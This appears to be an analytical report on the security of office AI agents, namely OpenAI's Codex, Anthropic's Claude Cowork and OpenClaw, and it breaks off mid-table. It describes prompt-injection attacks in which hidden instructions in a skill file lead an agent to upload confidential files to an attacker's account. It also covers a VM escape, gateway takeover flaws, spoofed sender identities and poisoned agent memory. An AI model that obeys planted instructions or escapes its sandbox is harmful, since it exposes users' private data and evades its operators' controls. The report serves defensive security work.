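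The published growth chart sets August 2025 to 1 and gives no head counts, but the number of non-developers using Codex that month can be roughly estimated. OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work*, released on 2 June 2026, reports more than 5 million weekly Codex users. About 20% were knowledge workers and a little over 5% used it for personal purposes, which makes about 1.25 million non-developers. Dividing by the chart's growth multiple of 137 gives roughly 9,000 people in August 2025. The real number will differ because organizational accounts grew faster and the study counts users over 28 days instead of a week, but it was probably in the thousands.

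The method may also overstate the growth. According to the notes under the chart, the researchers labelled each person by their requests in the 30 days before 11 June 2026. If they applied that label to the whole period, anyone who tried Codex in 2025 and gave it up would be missing from the starting count.

Many of the new users also had jobs close to software development. In organizations, the largest non-developer group was product and project managers, at 7% of Codex users. Finance and accounting staff made up 1%, and HR and recruiting staff 0.6%. Among individual accounts, the largest non-developer group was students and academics, also at 7%. Developers still made up about two-thirds of organizational users, based on the sum of the study's detailed categories.

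The June report found that 72% of knowledge workers used Codex each week to produce documents, images, spreadsheets and similar files, and that 46% used it to write code. One of its examples is Taiyo Inoue, a mathematics professor at California State University, who has Codex write scripts that update the assignments, calendars and announcements on his course pages. He estimates this saves him four to five hours a week. Codex does this administrative work by programming, but Inoue does not need to think of himself as a programmer.

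According to the same report, roughly half of users had more than one Codex task running at some point during the day. The study found that about a third of users outside OpenAI did so over a whole week, counting only tasks in separate conversations that overlapped by at least 30 seconds. The lower figure is better documented and suggests that most of these users still gave Codex one job at a time.

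### From five million users to ten million

In July, OpenAI announced that its agents had passed 10 million weekly users, twice the number it had reported for Codex at the end of May. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) notes that the new figure combines Codex with ChatGPT Work, is OpenAI's own unaudited estimate, and does not count paying customers or company seats.

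A Chinese report from a few days earlier, 凤凰网科技's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), noted that OpenAI had not explained what a person had to do to count as "active", or whether its running totals covered a day, a week or some other period. OpenAI had just lifted a five-hour usage limit on its paid plans, and it reset everyone's allowance as the count passed successive millions. Some of the 10 million were surely existing ChatGPT users trying a new feature while it cost them nothing extra. The figure shows that many people tried an agent once it appeared inside a product they already used, but not that Codex's user base doubled in seven weeks or that the new users stayed.

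### Whether other companies are following OpenAI

Johnston and colleagues concede that OpenAI is unusually favourable to agents and not typical of organizations today. Its employees know the newest models well, can use them without limit, get training, and share tips with each other. Management also wants them to use the tools. The researchers present OpenAI as a view of what agent use may look like elsewhere once there are few obstacles to it.

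OpenAI's experience suggests that non-programmers will use agents if their company pushes them to. In January 2026, Codex use in departments such as legal and recruiting was close to zero. By early April, Codex produced about 20% of these departments' tokens, and within another month about 75%, during an internal campaign with training sessions and regular feedback. If a legal department at another company adopted agents that quickly, the security team would have about a month to decide what the agents may access.

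OpenAI is a weaker guide to how quickly other companies will follow, because some of their obstacles exist for good reasons, such as a hospital's rules on patient records. The researchers list permissions and security requirements among the things that may affect adoption outside OpenAI.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, objects that every number in the study comes from the company that sells Codex. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) says OpenAI published the June report to win attention back from Anthropic's Claude, and Claude Cowork in particular, while both companies were preparing to go public. Constellation adds that the figures match what it had been hearing anecdotally, which gives some outside support for the direction of the trend but none for its size.

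Research on other AI tools suggests that more output doesn't necessarily mean different work. Johnston and colleagues cite a field experiment by Dillon and colleagues, in which workers received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. The workers saved time, especially on email, but the researchers found little evidence that the amount or mix of their tasks changed. That tool was an assistant, not a full agent, so the result may not apply to agents. Johnston and colleagues also cite Demirer and colleagues, who found that large gains from coding tools on individual tasks may only partly reach the finished product, because people at later stages become the bottleneck. The median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but this is very unlikely to mean that the legal team did 13 times as much legal work.

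OpenAI's data also suggest that office work in general had not shifted to agents by June 2026. More than four in five active users at outside organizations had not used Codex in the previous four weeks. They all already used an OpenAI product, so Codex users must have been a smaller share of all employees. The share using any agent could be higher, because the study leaves out rival products such as Claude Cowork and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, and agents like OpenClaw that employees install without approval.

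### What plugins and long tasks let an agent reach

A Codex plugin can grant several kinds of access in one installation, because it may contain skills, links to other applications, MCP settings and hooks like those that caused trouble in Claude Code. The employee with the receipts added permissions one at a time and could have considered each, but a marketing manager who connects Salesforce and Snowflake through plugins may assemble the whole lethal trifecta in a few minutes. Snowflake holds private data, and the Salesforce records may include text that customers wrote. A page built with Sites could carry the data out, since ChatGPT Work users can publish one to the open web.

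The Codex sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, so the company depends on the permissions set in each connected application. An employee's account often has broader permissions than any single task needs.

The share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. Much of the growth came from plugins and from custom skills that OpenAI does not distribute. A custom skill may contain only a team's rules for formatting charts, but the company has to check that itself.

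An agent can also gain wider access by operating a computer through its screen. A connector gives an agent access to one service, and an administrator can switch it off. An agent that clicks and types can use any program the employee has open, including an old payroll system that has no connector.

Long tasks also give the agent more time to run into a planted instruction, and the user less chance to notice. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours. The heaviest 1% of users ran about 71 hours or more of agent work in an average day, across several agents at once. They can't watch all of that work, so they can only check results afterwards, when an email or a file may already have left the company.

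Scheduled tasks can start with nobody present. For example, OpenAI suggests a ChatGPT Work task that updates a presentation when new feedback arrives by email. An outsider who knows the address could trigger the agent and supply the text it reads. If the task also has permission to send messages or publish pages, the agent could carry out a planted instruction overnight.

OpenAI's answer combines fixed limits with automated review. Administrators can choose which plugins employees may use, restrict network access, block sensitive actions in connected systems, and retrieve records of what the agent did. In auto-review, OpenAI's most advanced models check important actions involving connected tools before they happen. Like Claude Code's auto mode, this depends on a model's judgement. Anthropic published miss rates for auto mode, but OpenAI's launch announcement gives none for auto-review, so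 customers cannot tell from it how much to rely on the feature. The fixed limits are easier to trust, if an administrator sets them.

OpenAI went further in September with "dots", personal agents that are always on and act without a prompt. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that a dot watches connected email and calendars for changes the user may have missed, and browses the web from its own computer in the cloud. With the user's permission, it can sign in to websites with stored passwords. The separate computer keeps web browsing off the employee's laptop, but a dot signed in to a supplier's website may be able to do most of what the employee can do there. The user has to confirm every payment a dot makes through OpenAI's own payment service. Dots are on by default in Enterprise workspaces, so staff can use them unless the company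 turns them off.

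## Claude Cowork: an office agent inside a virtual machine

On 12 January 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, a product for people who do not program, built on the technology of Claude Code. The company had seen people use Claude Code for plenty of work unrelated to software. *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (Willison, 2026) described Claude Code as a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. In Cowork, the user connected a folder and described a task in ordinary language, without having to open a command line.

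At first, only Mac users on Max, an expensive plan for individuals, could use Cowork. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan got access on 16 January. By March, it was available as a research preview on Windows and on the company plans, Team and Enterprise, according to Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*. AI Productivity's *Claude Cowork Opens to All Paid Plans* reports that Anthropic took it out of limited availability on 9 April and added controls for administrators. On 7 July, Anthropic began offering it in web browsers and on phones.

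Anthropic's *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* says more than 90% of Cowork use was not software development. Business operations and content creation together made up roughly half. Typical tasks included reconciling a quarter's spending and turning a folder of contracts into a list of renewal dates. The announcement does not explain how Anthropic sorted the tasks or how many people it counted, but a high share of non-programming use is unsurprising for a product sold to office workers. Codex started as a tool for programmers, and most of its organizational users were still developers in June.

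### The first design

Because few of Cowork's users could judge whether a command was safe, Anthropic put the agent in a virtual machine on the user's own computer, using the virtualization software built into macOS and Windows. The virtual machine ran Linux and had its own files and processes.

If the employee with the forty receipts connects the receipts folder, Cowork makes that folder and a folder of Claude's own settings available inside the VM. Anthropic said the agent cannot see the rest of the computer. If the agent misunderstood a request to tidy up, it could ruin the receipts but should not be able to reach the employee's other documents.

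Cowork has three modes for a connected folder. In read-only mode, the agent can open files but cannot change them. In read-write mode, it can also create, edit and delete them. The third mode allows reading and writing but not deletion, which suits a folder where the agent should save a finished report. In this mode, the agent could presumably still replace good figures in a spreadsheet with bad ones. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide by a security vendor, says Cowork also asks before permanently deleting any file, whatever permission settings the user has chosen.

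Anthropic warns that software limiting an agent to approved folders must work out where a shortcut leads before deciding whether the agent may open it. Otherwise, a shortcut in an approved folder could give the agent access to a file elsewhere on the computer. Enterprise administrators can also restrict which folders employees may connect.

The user's login details stay outside the VM, in the operating system's password store. The VM receives only a token, a temporary pass with limited rights that covers one session. Anthropic can cancel the token without cancelling the user's own login. In the phishing exercise, Claude Code could send out an employee's cloud credentials because it could read the file that held them. An agent in Cowork's VM should find no such file, unless the user has saved passwords in the connected folder.

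Cowork also limited where the VM could send data, using a proxy and an allowlist of approved addresses, much as Claude Code's sandbox does.

In this first version, the agent loop ran inside the VM as an ordinary Linux user, with nothing to indicate that it was in a sandbox. Unlike Claude Code, Cowork had no program outside the sandbox that could exempt a command from the limits, so nobody could persuade Cowork to lift them.

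### An approved address and an attacker's account

Two days after the launch, PromptArmor, a company that checks AI products for security problems, showed that an attacker could steal files from Cowork without escaping the VM. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes a user who connected a folder of confidential property records and added a document that looked like a skill for real-estate work but contained hidden instructions. When the user asked Cowork to analyse the records, it followed the hidden instructions and, without asking for approval, uploaded a loan estimate containing financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers to the attacker's account.

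The allowlist excluded almost every outside address, but it had to include Anthropic's own, because Cowork cannot work without reaching its servers. Any developer with an Anthropic account can also store files through that address. The attacker had supplied a key to such an account along with the hidden instructions. When the agent uploaded the file, the proxy checked only the address, which was on the list, and let the upload through.

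This is like a company letting its staff send parcels only to one trusted bank, where anyone can rent a deposit box. The rule restricts where the parcels go but not who collects them.

Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but after this incident it concluded that approving an address gives the agent every function available there. The same is true of any company's allowlist. For example, an administrator might approve a file-sharing service so that agents can download the company's documents. If the service also accepts uploads to other people's folders, an attacker can use it to receive data. Even a well-known service with an honest owner can be a poor choice for an allowlist, because an attacker can open an account there too.

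Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the VM to intercept requests to Anthropic's address. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued to that VM for that session. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic could not check the token on its own servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer, and only the VM has a record of which token belongs to its session.

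The fix depends on Anthropic running both Cowork and the service that received the stolen files. It doesn't ensure that uploads to other companies' services go to the right account. For those services, administrators still need a control that distinguishes between accounts, or they have to leave the service's address off the allowlist.

PromptArmor demonstrated the theft on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, it got Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, to send out customer records through the same vulnerability. PromptArmor gives no success rate, so the tests do not show how often an ordinary attempt would work.

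Anthropic knew about the weakness before it launched Cowork. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had found it in the Claude.ai chatbot, and according to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged his report but did not fix the problem. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates the discovery to October 2025 but names Claude Code as the product. Launching Cowork increased the damage the flaw could do, because the chatbot's code could reach only files the user had given it, whereas Cowork could reach a whole folder on the user's computer. Anthropic was updating the VM by 16 January, according to Apostol's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (2026).

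### Why the agent moved out of the VM

The first design was also fragile. The agent ran inside the VM, so when the VM failed to start, the program froze and the user had no agent to help find the fault. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the user's own operating system. Only the commands and code that the agent runs stayed in the VM.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, from June 2026, the agent under the new arrangement can still talk to the user, read and write files in connected folders, and open web pages when the VM is unavailable. It cannot run commands or code until the VM recovers, but many office tasks, such as summarising a contract, can continue. As of June, organizations that had joined during the research preview were still waiting to move to this design.

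Anthropic says the change had little effect on security because the VM still restricts the code that the agent runs. This is a good argument about code, which could do almost anything if it ran outside the VM. But the agent's tools for reading files and fetching web pages now also run outside the VM, and Anthropic's application controls which folders and addresses they may use. A bug in the file tools could now expose anything that the employee's account can open, whereas in the first design it could expose only what the VM could reach.

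Anthropic's record suggests that the difference matters. The company found that established virtualization software held up well across its products, while components it wrote itself failed, including the proxy in the January attack. Moving the tools outside means relying on more components Anthropic wrote itself.

The documentation is also unclear about the network limits. Anthropic says the application enforces an organization's egress settings on the tools outside the VM, but Harmonic Security warns customers that these settings do not apply to web fetches, web searches or MCP servers. If Harmonic is right, data could still leave through these tools when an administrator thinks the agent has no network access. A company can check whether the settings apply by testing its own installation with harmless data.

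Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, the connector programs installed on the user's computer, out of the VM. They were hard to audit inside the VM and sometimes broke when Anthropic updated it. Some also had to communicate with other programs on the computer, such as a database, so they could not run in the VM. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs, and administrators can switch them off.

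This makes the servers easier to inspect, but they lose the protection of the VM. In the first design, a badly written connector could damage the VM and the connected folder. Outside the VM, it runs with whatever access the operating system gives it. An employee may reasonably think that everything in Cowork runs in a sealed environment, even though the connector they have just added runs outside it.

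### SharedRoot

On 23 July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI disclosed a flaw called SharedRoot, which let an agent in a local Cowork session escape the VM and read or change files across a Mac. They estimated that it affected about 500,000 Mac users who ran Cowork locally. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without issuing a fix, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026).

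Anthropic appears to have moved most users away from the flaw without repairing the local version of Cowork, though accounts differ. The Hacker News, which received the findings before publication, reports that the latest version ran in the cloud by default, which avoided the problem, but that people who chose to run it locally were still exposed. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* gives the same account. The Hacker News also calls the flaw "patched" in a less detailed passage, and OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, says Anthropic addressed it.

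According to the researchers, the VM had access to the Mac's entire disk, and permissions inside the VM hid everything except the connected folders. If so, the folder limit depended on the security of the Linux system running inside the VM, and one serious bug there could remove it. Anthropic described the rest of the computer as invisible, which would be true only while those permissions worked. A safer design would give the VM access only to the chosen folders, so that even an agent with full control of the VM would find no other files.

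### From the laptop to Anthropic's servers

Until July, Cowork worked only while the desktop app was open. Since then, it has run sessions in the cloud by default on most plans. In these sessions, the agent loop and the code both run in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic deletes the sandbox when the session ends. According to Harmonic Security, cloud sessions are off by default for Enterprise customers and on by default for Team customers.

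Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says all new tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run in the cloud since 6 October 2026, so individual users can no longer choose to run new tasks locally. Tasks already started on a user's own computer stay there until they finish. SharedRoot is therefore now mainly a risk for these older tasks and for companies that still run Cowork locally.

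| | First local design | Later local design | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Inside the VM | On the user's computer, outside the VM | On Anthropic's servers |
| Commands and code | Inside the VM | Inside the VM | In a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Local files | Connected folders | Connected folders | Connected folders, while the desktop app is open |
| Local MCP servers | Inside the VM | On the user's computer, outside the VM | On the user's computer, through the desktop app |
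| When the user closes the laptop | Work stops | Work stops | Work continues without local files |

In these sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the proxy that enforces the allowlist sits outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot change it. The sandbox cannot reach the customer's internal network. As in the local version, the agent's code gets only temporary passes, which in the cloud expire within hours. A separate part of Anthropic's system makes the connector requests, so connector logins also stay outside the sandbox. An agent that escaped from this sandbox would first reach Anthropic's infrastructure rather than an employee's laptop.

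In return, the company has to accept that when a task needs a local file, the desktop app sends a copy to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic says it does not train Claude on data from Team and Enterprise customers, and that it deletes the copies when the user deletes the session, subject to its retention rules. A company that must keep certain records on its own machines may be unable to use the service, however well Anthropic protects the copies.

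Cloud sessions also weaken a company's control through device management, the software it uses to set rules on employees' computers. Those rules apply to the Claude desktop app, so they still affect which local files and connectors a cloud session can reach. They do not apply to the sandbox on Anthropic's servers, so an administrator who has restricted Cowork on every laptop must also set limits for cloud sessions on the Claude administration page.

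Anthropic recommends Claude Code in the desktop app for individuals who want new tasks to stay on their own computers. An accountant who moved to Cowork to avoid programming tools would have to go back to one, whose sandbox Anthropic designed for people who can read commands.

Running the agent in the cloud does little to prevent prompt injection itself. A planted instruction may now take effect with nobody watching, because scheduled tasks run while the user's computer is off. In Anthropic's example, the agent prepares a briefing at six on a Monday morning from email threads, call transcripts and recent news. It also drafts a follow-up email but leaves it for the user to send, which is a sensible limit because a person sees the text before it goes out.

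Scheduled tasks can also repeat an attack. Anthropic warns that if planted instructions end up in an agent's memory or a connected folder, the agent may load them again each time it starts. A poisoned document that the employee opened once in March could affect every Monday briefing after that. Harmonic says that Anthropic advises against using scheduled tasks for sensitive data or actions with serious consequences, but that administrators can't turn them off separately.

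Computer use, in which the agent clicks and types on the user's screen, is another way for the agent to act outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Use Cowork safely* states that computer use is not limited to connected folders. It therefore carries the same risk as in Codex.

### What the security team can see

The virtual machine (VM) that isolates Cowork from the rest of the laptop also prevents the company's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software from inspecting the files or processes inside the VM. From outside, the VM looks like a single running program. EDR software has even less visibility into cloud sessions, because they do not run on the company's computers.

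According to Anthropic, Cowork activity in June 2026 did not appear in the company's audit logs, its data exports or the Compliance API, a service through which companies retrieve records of how employees use Claude. Anthropic's help page from March had told customers not to use Cowork for regulated work if they needed an audit trail. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* gives the missing records as the main reason the university kept the product disabled for everyone in its Claude organization. Conversation histories were stored only on users' computers, so the university would have had no central record to examine after an incident.

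Administrators could get some information through OpenTelemetry, a common format for sending records of software activity to a monitoring system. Anthropic says these records cover prompts, responses, tool use and errors. A security team could use them to reconstruct what happened, but Anthropic concedes that this is not live monitoring.

The June description is now partly out of date:

| Source of information | June 2026 | Later in 2026 |
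|---|---|---|
| Endpoint detection | Cannot see inside the VM | Cannot see inside the VM or cloud sessions |
| Audit-log export | No Cowork activity | Still none, according to Harmonic in September |
| Compliance API | No Cowork activity | Session transcripts, for Enterprise customers |
| OpenTelemetry | Available on Team and Enterprise plans | Available on Team and Enterprise plans |

The important change is that an Enterprise customer can now retrieve a single record of each session through the Compliance API, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. The record includes the user's verified identity, the prompts and responses, the content of web and MCP tool calls, and timestamps. If a confidential contract turned up in the wrong place, an investigator could check which employee's agent had opened it and what the agent did next. Anthropic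 calls this coverage a beta, but Harmonic Security says it has been generally available since 26 August.

Team customers do not get these transcripts. Harmonic also warns that the service's feed of account and administrator activity starts on the day the customer enables it, so a company that enables it after an incident will have no record there of earlier activity. Organizations that have switched on Anthropic's settings for American health-privacy law get no data from local sessions. Anthropic's contract with healthcare customers for handling patient data also does not cover Cowork, so a hospital would need more than better logs to use Cowork with that data.

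A transcript also records different things from EDR. It shows what the agent asked its tools to do, but may not show everything done by the programs the agent starts. For example, a short instruction to install software can lead to hundreds of changes. EDR would normally observe those changes as they happen and could stop the program, while a transcript usually helps the security team find out what went wrong after the damage is done.

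None of these records covers an employee who switches to a personal Claude account on the same laptop. Enterprise customers, but not Team customers, can have their network mark its traffic so that Claude accepts only the company's own accounts. Anthropic applied the same remedy to the January theft, checking the account as well as the address. Harmonic says that without this restriction, a company's settings are "a suggestion, not a control", because an employee can get around all of them by logging in with another account.

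### What office workers can be asked to check

Anthropic argues that companies also lose out by refusing to use agents, and that they lose more as agents take on work that used to need a person or a whole team. It accepts that some attacks will succeed but concludes that companies should still deploy agents if firm limits keep the possible damage small. Better models strengthen this case. Harmonic cites Anthropic tests in which attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5, before Anthropic added its other safeguards. With those safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Opus 5, but like the Trajectory Labs result, this does not prove the problem is solved.

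But at launch, Anthropic also asked users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. Willison objected that this was unfair to people who do not program. PromptArmor agreed, and pointed out that Anthropic told people to keep sensitive files away from Cowork while encouraging them to use it to organise their desktops, where many people keep such files.

PromptArmor's own demonstration supports the objection. The user saw an ordinary-looking document and asked an ordinary question. To notice the theft, they would have had to open a collapsed section of the screen, read the command inside and realise that the key in it belonged to somebody else. Many programmers would also have missed the theft. The address was Anthropic's, which might have reassured even a careful user.

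Anthropic's engineers later reached much the same view as Willison. They wrote in a May article that the strength of the isolation should depend on how well the user can supervise the agent. Even with the VM, users still face difficult decisions about which folders to connect, which connectors to add and which documents to trust, and these decisions determine what an attacker can gain.

Some of that advice is reasonable for an office worker. Anthropic's *Using Cowork safely*, from February, recommends a dedicated working folder and backups of important files. An accountant can copy receipts into a new folder without understanding Linux, and this limits the loss even if the agent obeys a planted instruction. The guidance also tells users to monitor what the agent does, which requires far more knowledge and constant attention. Even developers, who understood the commands, tired of approving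 Claude Code's requests within weeks.

Anthropic's case for deploying Cowork is therefore strongest in a company whose administrators restrict folders, connectors and network access before employees start using it. The case is weaker for a self-employed bookkeeper on a Pro plan, who handles the same kind of bank details but has no administrator. Harmonic notes that Cowork is always on for such customers. The bookkeeper must decide alone whether a new connector is safe, and has no security team to read the logs.

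## OpenClaw: an assistant employees install themselves

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat applications such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. An employee can install it and connect it to work email with an existing login, without the company having to buy or enable it. Administrators can set limits on Codex and Claude Cowork in advance, but they may not know that employees are using OpenClaw.

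### From a WhatsApp relay to a foundation

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer who had founded the document-software company PSPDFKit, published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025. He called it Warelay, short for WhatsApp Relay, and it sent and answered WhatsApp messages from the command line. Willison (2026) used the project's version history to trace its later names, which were CLAWDIS, Clawdbot, Moltbot and finally OpenClaw.

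The project was first called Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude, and Anthropic's lawyers asked for a change. It became Moltbot on 27 January 2026, but that name was unpopular, and according to OpenClaw's documentation, the project took its present name on 30 January. A security team that searched company laptops for "Clawdbot" in mid-January would also have needed to search for "Moltbot" and "OpenClaw" by the end of the month.

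Interest in the project surged in the same few days, helped by Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened when the project was first renamed. In mid-February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and would transfer the project to an independent foundation, as Willison (2026) noted. The OpenClaw Foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August. ETV Bharat's *OpenClaw 2.0 Released As The Open-Source AI Assistant's Biggest Update Yet* (2026) reports that 933 people contributed to it, 569 of them for the first time.

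### What runs on the laptop

Suppose a sales manager installs OpenClaw on her work laptop, links it to Telegram, and gives it access to her email, calendar and customer records. From the airport, she texts it to move tomorrow's meeting and send the customer a revised quote.

Her message first reaches the gateway, a program that stays running on the laptop. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), the gateway assembles the prompt and starts the agent loop, which can run programs on the laptop. The manager can use her files and accounts from her phone whenever the laptop is on, but an attacker can also try to connect to the gateway during that time. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) points out that every other component relies on the gateway to establish trust, so whoever controls it can reach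 all of them.

Employees use OpenClaw through chat applications instead of a separate program. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts more than twenty supported services. The manager has nothing new to learn, which probably explains much of OpenClaw's appeal. But other people can also send messages through these services. OpenClaw requires a pairing code before it accepts direct messages from unknown senders, which should stop strangers from giving it orders. The code does not protect against malicious instructions in an email that the manager asks the agent to summarise.

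To send the quote, OpenClaw needs access to the manager's accounts, so it stores the passwords and keys for them. It also has its own web browser, which can stay logged in to websites. The manager can then start work in several applications with one text message, without logging in again, but a thief who gets into OpenClaw obtains all of those logins at once. Ying and colleagues found that OpenClaw often kept secrets in unencrypted files, and The Register reported in August that version 2.0 still did not encrypt stored passwords and keys.

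OpenClaw also has a lasting memory: it writes what it learns to text files and loads the relevant parts into later prompts. The manager has to explain only once that a certain customer wants quotes in euros. As in Cowork, a planted instruction can last just as long, and *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) warns that it can outlast its original source. OpenClaw may also drop a safety instruction when it shortens a long prompt, as happened before an OpenClaw agent deleted Summer Yue's email.

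Finally, the agent can act without receiving a message. It runs tasks at set times, and a "heartbeat" wakes it at regular intervals to check for work. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026) gives the example of an agent that watches a mailbox for security notices and alerts the user on Telegram when one concerns a product they run. The manager's agent could also follow up on unanswered quotes every Friday. These tasks carry the same risk as Cowork's scheduled tasks, but they run without a sandbox like Cowork's because OpenClaw has the user's full access by default.

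The danger depends on how OpenClaw is set up. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) lists conditions that increase it, including sharing the agent among several people, letting outsiders reach it through a chat service, using third-party skills, and giving it access to sensitive accounts. Hardly any of these apply to a hobbyist who runs OpenClaw on a spare computer to control the lights, but several apply to the sales manager.

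### What the popularity figures count

GitHub users can "star" a project, much as they would bookmark a web page. When OpenClaw announced its final name, it reported more than 100,000 stars and 2 million website visitors in a single week. In May 2026, Pirch and colleagues recorded 366,200 stars, which made it the sixth most-starred project on GitHub. The stars show that many programmers found OpenClaw interesting, but not how many of them installed it. Employees can also install it without a GitHub account.

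Security companies come closer to measuring use by scanning the internet for gateways that respond. The count by one of them, Bitsight, rose from 679 on 27 January to 31,674 on 8 February. Most of the increase probably came from new installations, although scanners may also have become better at recognising the software, which had just changed its name twice.

*ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to classify autonomous agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 instances on the internet, about sixteen times Bitsight's February count. Of those, it describes over 30,000 as having serious security risks and over 15,000 as open to known attacks that let an outsider run code. Some of the difference from Bitsight's count must be growth, but trackers can also differ in what they count as an instance and whether they include ones that have since disappeared.

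These scans also miss any gateway that accepts connections only from its own computer, which is the kind of installation a company would most like to find. The sales manager's laptop, for example, would not appear in any of these counts. For the instances that do appear, the internet address rarely shows whether the owner is an employee, a student or a security researcher.

Token Security, another security vendor, found unapproved use of OpenClaw inside 22% of its customer companies. Of the three measures, this is the most informative about office use. But it is a share of companies, so a single engineer using OpenClaw is enough to put a company of 10,000 people in the 22%. Token Security's customers are also not a random sample of employers.

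None of the three shows how many companies chose OpenClaw, set it up for their staff and maintain it. Token Security counted use that companies had not approved. The software is free, so there are no sales records to provide that number either.

### Connections that seemed local

Early versions of the gateway treated connections from the same computer as safer than connections from outside. Someone who can already run programs on a laptop has little need to break into its agent, but the laptop's web browser also runs code from every website the user visits. Two serious vulnerabilities in early 2026 came from overlooking this.

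Researchers at the security company DepthFirst found the first flaw, CVE-2026-25253. OpenClaw has a control page that the user opens in a browser. According to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026), the page accepted a gateway address from a web link without checking it, then sent the user's access token to that address. One click on a malicious link could let an attacker take control of the agent, switch off safety settings and run commands on the computer. The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

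Users who had restricted their gateway to local connections were also vulnerable because, according to GitLab's advisory, their own browser made the connection. The official US record, which NIST (2026) published on 1 February, classifies the flaw as an incorrect transfer between "spheres", or zones that should have different levels of trust.

Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), published on 26 February, described a second flaw, which Oasis called ClawJacked. Any website a user visited could connect to the gateway on the same computer and take control of the agent, without the user clicking a particular link. The attacker needed the gateway's password but could guess it. Oasis stressed that the flaw was in the gateway itself, "running exactly as documented" (quoted in The Hacker News, 2026), with no add-ons installed. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could have told the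 agent to search a developer's Slack history for keys, read private messages, or copy files from connected devices.

OpenClaw fixed the two flaws separately, about four weeks apart. Ying and colleagues treat them as one flaw, but they do identify the mistake behind both. By default, the gateway did not require strict authentication for connections from the computer it ran on.

The project responded quickly. It fixed CVE-2026-25253 in a version released on 30 January, shortly before the details became public, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. It fixed ClawJacked within 24 hours of receiving the report. Techzine's *Flaw in OpenClaw allows complete takeover of AI agent* says this fix reduced the trust placed in local connections, so it dealt with the cause as well as the specific attack. By contrast, Anthropic, a far larger organization, had known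 for months about the weakness that PromptArmor exploited in Cowork.

A fix protects only the people who install it, though. OpenClaw published 106 updates in the 230 days before work on version 2.0 interrupted the pace, so someone who ignored it for two weeks could fall half a dozen versions behind. A company's IT department checks for outdated versions of the software it manages, but nobody checks a program the department doesn't know about.

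### What the academic analyses found

Suwansathit and colleagues examined 470 security advisories (notices of individual vulnerabilities) filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. The gateway was the subject of 121, including 7 critical and 47 high-severity ones. Another 119 concerned the links to chat services, so these two parts accounted for just over half the total.

The high total of 470 partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws. OpenClaw was famous and its code was public, while outsiders can't search the full code of a commercial agent. The total also depends on the method of counting: Pirch and colleagues report a little over 100 CVEs for a similar period, 5 of them critical. The mistakes that recur across the advisories are better evidence about the design than the total is.

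One of them concerned how the software identified senders. An OpenClaw user can list the people whose messages the agent should accept. According to thirteen advisories, the software checked this list against a name that senders can change, such as a display name, instead of the permanent number that the chat service assigns to each account. Anyone who took an approved colleague's name could give the agent orders. The developers who connected OpenClaw to the different chat services each made this mistake separately because the project had no shared code for checking identity. For Telegram, an automated test checked that matching by username worked, and the fix reversed the test's expected result.

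Ten advisories describe chat links that accepted incoming messages without verifying that the chat service had sent them, often because these links, too, trusted local traffic and exempted it from the check.

The optional sandbox used Docker, a common program for running software in isolated containers, but OpenClaw passed on settings without checking whether they would open the container to the rest of the computer. Developers added 691 lines of code to fix this. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw made decisions about trust in too many separate places. They show that an attacker could take over the computer by combining three flaws, none of them rated critical. They recommend a single point that checks each request from start to finish.

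Pirch and colleagues ran 16 attacks against OpenClaw and three related agents. They used the recommended default settings and tried each attack up to three times.

| Agent | Approach | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that did not apply |
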